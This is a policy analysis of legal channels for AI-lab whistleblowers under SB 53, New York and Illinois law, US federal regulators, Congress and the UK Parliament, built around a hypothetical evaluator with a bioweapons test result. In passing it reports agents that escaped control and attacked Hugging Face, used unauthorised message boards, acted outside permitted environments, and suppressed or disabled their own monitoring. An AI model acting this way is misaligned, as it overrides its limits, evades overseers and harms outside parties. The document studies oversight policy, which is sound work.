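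She could reduce her risk by using the inbox to describe the problem in general terms and ask whether it falls within the Office's remit before she sends any transcripts. That would also keep the hazardous details out of the first message. The answer could take 14 working days, and her colleagues would still be using the model during that time.

If she worked in San Francisco, the Office would understand her evidence just as well, but she would depend much more on staying anonymous. In version A, she could also report the false statement to the SEC and might gain some protection, but she would probably not have that option in version B. Because so few colleagues know about her result, a detailed question from Brussels could identify her.

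## Can state authorities and existing sector regulators handle AI reports?

An evaluator in San Francisco who reports to the EU AI Office has little protection if her employer finds out, but more if she reports to state or federal authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers, and several federal regulators already have power over some of these companies' activities. These authorities have investigators and can go to court, but few are likely to have staff who can interpret a dangerous test result.

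### Who can report under California's law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so it is not always clear which ones the law covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. By July, a handful of models had passed the computing threshold and analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

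A person's job at one of these companies determines what they can safely report. The law gives the most protection to a "covered employee", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

| | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a violation of the law, including SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Reports a catastrophic danger where no law is broken | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

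Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read the definition of a covered employee. LawAI thinks it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The evaluator with the bioweapons result would almost certainly qualify, but a software engineer who found her transcripts while repairing a storage system might not, even though he would be reporting the same danger.

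Leaving out contractors is a more serious gap, because frontier developers often hire outsiders to test their models. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few would want to rely on that. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

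Covered employees get fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing.

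The official penalty for retaliation is small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, since she can recover damages and legal fees.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month and share the reports with directors every quarter. This should make it harder for one manager to suppress a warning, as happened to some of the insiders in the drug industry. But an employee who uses the channel in good faith is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe her report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company worked out who she was and fired her. LawAI notes that the law does not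 explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
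- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can readily find elsewhere. An insider worried about a military use of a model may therefore have no protection under this part of the law, even if many lives are at stake.

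The evaluator's result fits the first category well, and an effective biological weapon could easily harm more than 50 people. Other dangers are harder to fit. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, as does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count either, whatever its scale. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who learns that a model encourages emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. This is a danger to public health, but it probably isn't a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

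The Hugging Face breach shows how hard the calculation would be for someone trying to prevent an incident. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Nobody died, and no reported loss came near $1 billion. The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier could have argued that escaped agents might do far worse damage, such as to a hospital. But they would have had to decide whether the risk was big enough before they knew what the agents would attack.

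They might have been safer reporting a broken rule. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If OpenAI's framework had promised more monitoring than its tests had, any employee could have reported the violation without estimating casualties. An insider in California should therefore read her employer's framework before she reports anything.

### The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services

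Companies and their employees report to different offices. A company must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority could be the police instead of OES. Covered employees who want to report a catastrophic danger must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company.

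An earlier version of the bill had the attorney general receive the companies' incident reports too, according to a California State Assembly (2025) analysis. The final arrangement could lead employees to report to the wrong agency. OES has an online portal for incident reports from the public, and an employee could easily assume that she should use it. General California law would protect her if she reported a violation there, because OES is a government agency. But if the company had broken no law, she would be unprotected for reporting a danger to OES that she could have safely reported to the attorney general.

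Most of what insiders know would not count as an incident, because the definition generally requires that someone has already suffered harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The evaluator's result involves neither harm nor deception, so her company would not have to report it within 15 days.

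The result might still reach OES another way. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. If the evaluator's test counts as such an assessment, leaving it out could break the law. Comparing what the two offices receive would help, and SB 53 allows each to pass reports to other state agencies.

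OES has made some preparations. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers developers and the public a secure portal for incident reports and risk summaries. The centre already brings together several state bodies, including the attorney general's office, according to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. OES has also gained at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who previously worked on Ziosi's Carnegie report at Oxford University.

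Neither OES nor the attorney general appears to have published figures on the reports it has received. Both must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, OES on incidents and the attorney general on employees' disclosures. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register, shows no OES report filed yet. The first reports could include information that the EU AI Office has not published, such as how many insiders have come forward, but the law does not require the attorney general to say what he did about their disclosures.

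The attorney general's channel is an older whistleblower hotline that takes calls about every kind of employer and refers them to the appropriate agency. SB 53 lets covered employees use it but doesn't require the attorney general to reply, although a company must reply every month to an employee who reports to it. The law exempts reports to the attorney general from public records requests. Before passing a report to another agency, officials must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law doesn't list the risk of exposing the employee among these factors.

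### When the company has broken no law

SB 53 protects the evaluator who reports a danger, but it does not forbid a company from using a dangerous model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. LawAI concludes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has done none of these things. OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

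These penalties apply only to large developers. SB 53 also bars a company that has trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets no civil penalty for doing so. This could include new companies with a lot of investment and little revenue.

The attorney general can also sue under other laws, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. News accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

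The investigation produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes and to make each defendant pay $2,500 for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law and surrender any resulting profits. An OpenAI spokesman says that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the breach (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

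The nuisance claim matters most for insiders who have found a danger but no broken rule. If the court accepts that developing models without adequate safeguards can be a public nuisance, the attorney general will have grounds to act on some reports that SB 53 protects but does not help him pursue. The court has not ruled yet, and this case is easier to argue than the evaluator's because the agents attacked another company. A judge might be much less willing to find a nuisance when a model has only answered questions in a test.

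Neither account suggests that an insider prompted the lawsuit. Bonta had a public breach, an identified victim and OpenAI's incident report, published on 26 August. He would have needed an insider to tell him about the monitoring problems before July.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law is better suited to dangerous AI than California's AI-specific one. The New York law protects employees who tell a public body about something they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that it also covers contractors and that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Employees must normally try to raise the matter with their employer first, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

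An outside tester who finds that a model will help with a weapon could therefore be protected if she works in New York but not in California. Most frontier developers are based in California, which limits how many insiders the New York law can help.

New York is also creating a more specialised recipient. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the state's frontier AI law, sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department regulates banks and insurers, so its staff are used to examining companies and handling confidential records. But the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the office has no track record. Its value to insiders will depend on whether it hires people who can test models and tells developers' employees they can contact it.

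Illinois passed a law closer to California's in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion and a similar definition of a covered employee. Employees can report through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Companies must send incident reports within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois attorney general will therefore receive both employee and company reports, while California's attorney general gets company reports only if OES passes them on.

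Illinois also requires large developers to register with its emergency management agency before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to cover a share of the agency's administrative costs. From 2028 they will need an annual audit by an independent third party. Registration is much weaker than a nuclear licence because the agency does not have to find a model safe first, but it gives the state a list of the companies and a budget that could pay for technical staff.

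Lawyers disagree about whom the Illinois act protects. Morrison Foerster describes protection for covered employees, while Crowell & Moring says the act also protects contractors and affiliates. Until a court or the attorney general clarifies this, a contractor would need legal advice before reporting.

The state's general Whistleblower Act may be more useful. Since 2025 it has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it has no 50-casualty threshold. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the new AI law also amends this act to cover reports of violations of the AI law.

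The whistleblower provisions in Illinois's frontier AI law start on 1 January 2027, a year before large developers must have a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During 2027, an insider will be able to report a catastrophic danger, but the attorney general won't be able to penalise the company for breaking a framework that the state does not yet require.

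### What federal regulators can reach

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority" but does not define the term. The term probably includes CAISI. If so, the evaluator in California would have a protection that federal law does not clearly provide. LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Finding a federal authority with power over the danger is the harder problem.

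The SEC can act when a company, public or private, deceives investors. It is the only federal regulator publicly known to have received a formal complaint from insiders at a frontier developer about their employer's treatment of whistleblowers. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, including SEC Rule 21F-17. They objected to terms that required employees to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

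More than two years later, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any direct action, according to AIWI. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so this does not prove it ignored the complaint. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and AIWI believes the case influenced SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The complaint seems to have had more visible effect on legislators than on the regulator that received it. The complaint also concerned the kind of problem the SEC understands best, since a lawyer can read an exit agreement and see whether it blocks reports.

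The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's remedies can apply to the technology itself. In 2021, for example, it required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. But the FTC's powers centre on consumers, and the people at risk from a biological weapon may never have used the model.

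Safety regulators have stronger powers over narrower groups of products. The FDA can act against AI that a company sells to diagnose or treat patients, but a general chatbot usually falls outside its authority even if people ask it for medical advice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order the recall of a car with a defective automated driving system. It also pays awards to insiders in the motor industry, including more than $24 million in 2021 to a whistleblower who reported safety failures at Hyundai and Kia. A worker who finds that a self-driving system runs stop signs can therefore report it to a regulator that has engineers and the power to get the cars off the road. If the employer retaliates, the worker can file a complaint with OSHA.

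The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses export controls to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. An insider who learns that colleagues have sent advanced chips to a prohibited buyer should report it there. The department can extend controls to new technologies without waiting for Congress, so it might be able to restrict access from abroad to a dangerous model. But export controls are a poor way to stop American employees from using a model in their own office.

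| What the insider knows | Who has clear power to act |
|---|---|
| The company gave investors false safety results | SEC |
| The company misled customers about safety | FTC and state attorneys general |
| An AI diagnostic device misses tumours | FDA |
| A self-driving system ignores stop signs | NHTSA |
| Staff sent controlled technology to a prohibited buyer | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| A large developer broke its own safety framework | California's attorney general |
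| An unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Nobody, unless the company also broke a rule |
| Agents inside a company disable their monitoring | No federal regulator; California requires a report if this materially increases catastrophic risk |
| A model does AI research faster than staff can check it | Nobody |

None of these regulators clearly covers the last three dangers, because their powers usually depend on a sale, a public statement, a shipment or an injury, and a dangerous capability can exist before any of these occurs. Even the federal programme that controls dangerous pathogens regulates only the laboratories that hold them and has no authority over a model that explains how to make one.

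According to Boone's description of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If another company discovered the same thing and kept quiet, an employee who wanted a federal regulator to intervene would struggle to find one with the authority to do so.

### Investigators who need experts

Existing authorities can start work immediately. A new federal office would need legislation, a budget and staff before it could open a case, whereas Bonta already had lawyers, investigators and the power to issue a subpoena. A court order also has more force than CAISI's advice, and a company that disagrees with the state can challenge the evidence before a judge. In addition to California, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, so several attorneys general are gaining experience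 with AI companies.

State attorneys general are also fairly independent of the federal officials who promote AI. California's voters elect theirs separately from the governor, and the president cannot dismiss him. He may still have political reasons to sue a technology company or to leave it alone, since he is elected and the state's economy depends heavily on such companies. But CAISI needs the cooperation of the evaluator's employer for its other work, and she would have less reason to worry that the attorney general does.

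Critics reply that these authorities would not understand the reports. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argued, before the law had been tested, that California's government had almost no AI expertise. It cited an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees, all of whom had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The unanimous answer suggests that the sample was small, and the question was about government in general rather than a particular office. Still, employees with so little confidence in government are unlikely to call a hotline that also takes complaints about unpaid wages and kitchen safety.

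The Madoff case supports the critics, because the SEC could demand any record and its staff still failed to ask for the right ones. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI is only partial evidence against them, because a lawyer can easily understand a count of incidents, especially when the company supplies it, but would need a specialist to interpret the evaluator's transcripts.

The attorney general can do this without a large laboratory of his own. SB 53 already lets him send reports to the federal government, so he could ask CAISI to interpret the transcripts while his staff obtained the company's records. He could also hire a few specialists, and California could follow Illinois in charging large developers for the cost. LawAI recommends that OES and the attorney general get access to outside expertise and work closely together. To help insiders, the offices would need to agree in advance on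 who can see a report and how to protect hazardous details, because the hotline's staff may never have handled instructions for making a weapon.

Even with the right expertise, a state attorney general would have trouble acting quickly. A lawsuit can take years, as the Ranbaxy case did, and the company's staff could keep using the model in the meantime. A judge can order a temporary halt, but the attorney general would first have to show that the company had probably broken the law. The FDA and NHTSA can act faster in their own fields because Congress gave them powers over dangerous products as well as dishonest companies. No state has given an official equivalent power over frontier models.

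### The evaluator's report to the attorney general

In version A, the evaluator works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer that has falsely stated that its model passed its biological safety tests. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The company could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that would be difficult after she had told her managers about her result. She is protected if she reports the statement to the attorney general, who can demand the test records and seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

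She should also consider writing to the SEC if the statement could have misled investors. That report could give her the stronger protection of the Dodd-Frank Act and possibly an award. The FTC could also pursue the company if the statement deceived customers, but it would add little protection for her. Several authorities can punish the lie in version A, and any of them might get the company to correct it, but the company could withdraw the false statement and keep using the model.

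In version B, the company has said nothing. SB 53 still protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk, which her transcripts should give her. The attorney general would have to look for a violation. The company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, so he could check whether managers followed it after they learned of her result. He could also ask OES whether the company's latest quarterly summary mentioned the test.

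Suppose she told her managers on 10 February and the company sent a summary on 31 March that omitted the result. That omission might be the violation the attorney general needs. But if the summary described the result accurately and the framework allowed staff to keep using the model, the company would have complied with SB 53. The attorney general and OES would both know about the danger, but the attorney general's only remaining option might be a nuisance claim, which no court has yet accepted for an unreleased model.

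## What can a legislature do with a report?

A legislature can take up a danger even if no company has broken a law, which California's attorney general may be unable to do. Members of the US Congress can question executives in public, committees can demand documents, and the two chambers can change the law. But Congress has no central office that receives reports from insiders, and none of its offices is equipped to test a model.

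### How a report reaches Congress

An insider has to choose among 535 members of Congress and dozens of committees. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains and advises other House offices on how to handle disclosures, but it cannot accept them itself. In 2021 it gave 49 basic training sessions, advised on 139 cases and worked with 224 offices and committees, according to *Two Years Later House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds Reports Success*.

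The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* suggests looking for a committee responsible for the subject or a member with a good record of helping insiders. The choice matters because a committee chair can often compel a company to answer questions that an ordinary member can only ask.

The aide who takes the call should first agree on ground rules with the insider, including whether the office may reveal the source. Following the office's *Whistleblower Intake Checklist*, the aide then asks how the insider got the information, whether colleagues can support it and who else has received it. Before sending a letter to the company, staff should let the insider check it for identifying details. No office has to take a case, even if the insider alleges a crime. Under the checklist, staff should not promise timelines they may miss.

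The Ombuds also tells House staff not to ask for documents at first, because the employer may accuse the insider of theft. *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*, its guide for House offices, recommends starting with a summary, to which the insider can add a list of records for Congress to request from the company. This would suit the evaluator with the bioweapons result, because staff could learn which test records to demand without holding instructions for a weapon. Congress can receive and use trade secrets without restriction, but the person who sends them may still face a lawsuit.

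House rules forbid members and staff from publicly identifying an insider without written consent, with some exceptions. The rules don't bind the Senate, and they cover only public disclosure, so they might not stop an aide from privately giving the insider's name to the company's lobbyist. The checklist has staff warn insiders that confidentiality is "never 100% secure".

### Classified information

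If a report contains classified information, the law protects the insider only if the report goes through an authorised channel. All members of Congress can receive classified material, but their staff need a security clearance.

An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The concern must involve an intelligence activity. An engineer who adapts a model for an intelligence agency might be able to use this process, but the evaluator, who found a danger in a commercial model, could not.

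Her transcripts would probably not be classified either, though they could be as dangerous as many documents that are. The intelligence committees have secure rooms and cleared staff, so the transcripts would be safer with them than in most members' offices. But the committees don't have to accept a report about a company's own product.

Classified channels would matter much more if the government took over the development of advanced AI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a channel for technical staff to dispute safety decisions and have those disputes resolved. A surrogate would speak for them to keep them anonymous. She also wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models.

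### Letters, subpoenas and laws

Congress can respond to a report in several ways, most of which require the support of people other than the member who received it.

| Tool | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | The company can refuse to answer |
| Subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | Enforcing it can take months or years |
| Hearing | A committee | Public testimony reveals the witness |
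| Referral | Any member or committee | The authority decides whether to act |
| New law | Both chambers, normally with the president's approval | Passing it can take years |

Congress could subpoena the evaluator's test records but would need outside specialists to repeat the test. It can order a company to stop using a model only by passing a law. A committee can still pressure executives by making them explain under oath why they ignored a warning.

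### When the law protects a report to Congress

No federal statute protects every private-sector employee who reports to Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who tell a member or committee about suspected fraud on shareholders. It might protect an employee of Google or Microsoft in version A, where the company has published a false safety statement, but not in version B, where the company has said nothing.

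A lesser-known law, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2013, could help in version B. It extended protection to employees of federal contractors who tell a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so some of their staff may already have this protection. But it is uncertain how closely the danger must relate to the contract. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who told a government body about the risk before the Hugging Face breach.

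State law is also uneven. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to a "federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. An employee could argue that Congress is part of the federal government and has the power to investigate. The company could reply that an "authority" is a body that enforces the law. A committee with subpoena power would fit the term better than a single member, but no court appears to have decided the question.

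New York's general whistleblower law avoids the problem because its definition of a public body includes Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, along with their members and staff. Someone in New York could therefore report a danger to a city councillor and be protected. The New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a set of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Former insiders warned at the hearing about losing control of AI, and Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how large the risk was.

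Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would explicitly protect reports to Congress. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021, including research showing that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors, and she gave documents to the Wall Street Journal. She also approached congressional offices that had worked on technology and sat on the relevant committees, according to The Signals Network's *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022).

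On 5 October 2021 she testified to a Senate subcommittee, where senators from both parties welcomed her. Facebook had paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram a week earlier, after the newspaper's articles. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and more than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta, in 2023.

Congress was slower to act. Two senators from the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The SEC does not appear to have announced any case based on her complaints.

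Haugen had advantages that the evaluator lacks. Most people could understand her documents, she was willing to be named, and publicity suited her. The redacted copies that her lawyers prepared for Congress soon reached a large group of news organisations, which published many more stories. If the evaluator's transcripts spread in the same way, they could help someone make a weapon.

### OpenAI in 2024

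Insiders' complaints about OpenAI's exit agreements and safety practices led members of Congress to write several letters in the summer of 2024. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) describes one from five senators, who asked about employee agreements and reports of rushed safety tests. Grassley sent his own letter about the agreements. In another, Warren and Trahan recalled that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee contradicted the company.

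That September, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee that there had been long periods when security weaknesses would have let hundreds of engineers steal the company's most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified at the same hearing.

These events had some effect. OpenAI told the senators that it would not enforce its old nondisparagement terms, although it had already begun releasing former employees from them in May, after press coverage. Grassley introduced his bill the following May. But Congress passed no law on the dangers the witnesses described, and no committee publicly subpoenaed the company.

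### What Congress learned about the Hugging Face breach

Events in 2026 show that what a legislature learns depends heavily on who asks. In August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs he wanted. Casar (2026) then listed nine matters the company had not addressed, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any government agency about the breach. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, reports that Anthropic also failed to say how many times a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment.

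Casar had little power to force an answer. His party was in the minority, so he and 18 other Democrats had to ask the Republican Speaker to schedule hearings with the chief executives, as Common Dreams reported. California's attorney general, who could issue a subpoena, made more progress on a similar question.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, was in a stronger position than Casar. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI three weeks to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. He argued that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unauthorised message boards, and that it restarted tests in July without understanding what the agents were doing, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

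His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and risked almost $2 million in equity by refusing to sign its exit agreement. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he estimates an approximately 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

Much of what members knew came from public sources. Hawley cited researchers' public warnings and OpenAI's published investigation. Blumenthal (2026) asked the company seven detailed questions, with footnotes to an evaluator's report, newspaper articles, posts on X and a discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum. House Democrats learned of the two OpenAI employees' warnings from the New York Times, because the company's August reply to Casar had not mentioned them, as Constantin notes.

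Some insiders go directly to Congress. Senator Grassley said in remarks his office published in 2025 that AI whistleblowers had come to him, but he did not say how many or what happened next. A confidential report can lead to a letter without anyone outside the office knowing about the report, so insiders probably contact Congress more often than the public cases suggest.

Still, an insider could reasonably conclude that going public gets more attention, despite the weaker legal protection. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a letter on X that drew more than 100 million views in a few days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill.

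### Members of Parliament

In Britain, every member of the House of Commons is a prescribed person, so a worker who reports to one is protected under nearly the same conditions as a worker who reports to a regulator. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that it concerns a matter covered by the official list of prescribed persons.

That list does not mention dangerous AI capabilities, but the Health and Safety Executive's entry covers risks to the public from people's work. An evaluator in London could argue that her result shows such a risk. If a tribunal agreed, her report to an MP would be protected even if her company had broken no law. This protection is clearer than what most American employees have when they contact Congress.

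An MP has less power than a regulator but can question ministers, and parliamentary privilege protects MPs from being sued for what they say in the chamber. Select committees can summon witnesses and documents but have little practical means of punishing someone who refuses. In 2018 a Commons committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American businessman who was visiting London. It also repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg to testify, but he never did.

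### Independence, partisanship and expertise

A legislature is most useful when the executive branch is part of the problem. The president can dismiss the officials who run CAISI, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* probably the heads of most regulators too, but he cannot dismiss members of Congress. Suppose an engineer learns that a federal agency is using a model that ignores its operators' instructions. SB 53 may not protect the engineer's report, and the agency's officials may not want to hear it. A congressional committee can question both the agency and the company, and the agency depends on Congress for its budget. David Graham similarly testified to Congress after his managers at the FDA resisted his findings on Vioxx.

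Congress can also act on a danger that existing law does not cover. A regulator may have to close the case if it finds no violation, but a committee can respond by drafting a new law.

The obvious objection to reporting to a legislature is partisanship. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accusing him of an "alarmist approach" to AI before the company sold shares to the public, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Panic-inducing'*. An employee with a frightening test result may expect worse treatment than Amodei received. Only Democrats signed the October letter about the fired OpenAI researchers.

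But Congress has not split neatly along party lines over the Hugging Face breach. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)), and senators from both parties sent their own questions. An insider can reduce the risk by asking to speak to the chair and the senior minority member together. It is harder for members to agree on what to do. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe Congress as still divided after the insiders' warnings.

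The risk of leaks is a more serious objection for this kind of evidence. Members benefit from publicity, and a report may pass through several aides before anyone decides what to do with it. Following the Ombuds' advice to begin with a summary reduces this risk.

Congress also has few people who could judge her evidence. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science. Blumenthal's letter shows that a Senate office can ask precise technical questions, including about changes to a model's design that make its reasoning harder to monitor. But outside researchers had already published the analysis behind those questions. If his staff had received an unpublished transcript, they would have had no such analysis to work from.

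Outside experts can fill part of this gap. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Such briefings work for general advice, but showing an insider's evidence to outsiders increases the chance of a leak.

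In-house advisers would be better. GAO already has a science and technology team, and a few AI evaluators with security clearances could join it to advise any committee that received a report. They would be hard to recruit because frontier developers pay far more than Congress does. Specialists on loan from a national laboratory might be easier to get. Even the best advisers could not make Congress act quickly, since they would have no more power over a company than the committee they advised.

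### The evaluator's report to a committee

Suppose the evaluator in version B works in San Francisco, and on 1 March she sends a short summary and a list of test records to a Senate committee whose chair is interested in AI.

Staff might take two weeks to interview her and draft a letter. If the chair allowed three weeks for a reply, as Hawley did, the answer would arrive on 5 April. If the company refused to hand over the records, the committee could issue a subpoena and allow two more weeks to comply. Even if the company did not go to court, her colleagues would have used the model for seven more weeks before the committee saw any test results.

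The committee could move faster by calling the chief executive and threatening a public hearing. Some companies would restrict the model to avoid a hearing. The threat would work less well on a company that was confident the public would never understand the result, or that knew the committee could not safely reveal the details.

The letter could expose her unless the committee asked every frontier developer for all its biological tests on models in internal use. A request that broad would take the companies longer to answer and leave the committee with far more material than its staff could interpret.

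Her legal position would also be weaker than if she had gone to the attorney general. SB 53 clearly protects her report to him, but if she also wrote to Congress, the company could claim that it fired her only for that. She could avoid this by reporting only to the attorney general and asking him to pass the report to the committee, since the law allows him to share such reports with the federal government. He would not have to agree, and she would be relying on two offices instead of one.

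## Should one office receive every report, or should insiders choose?

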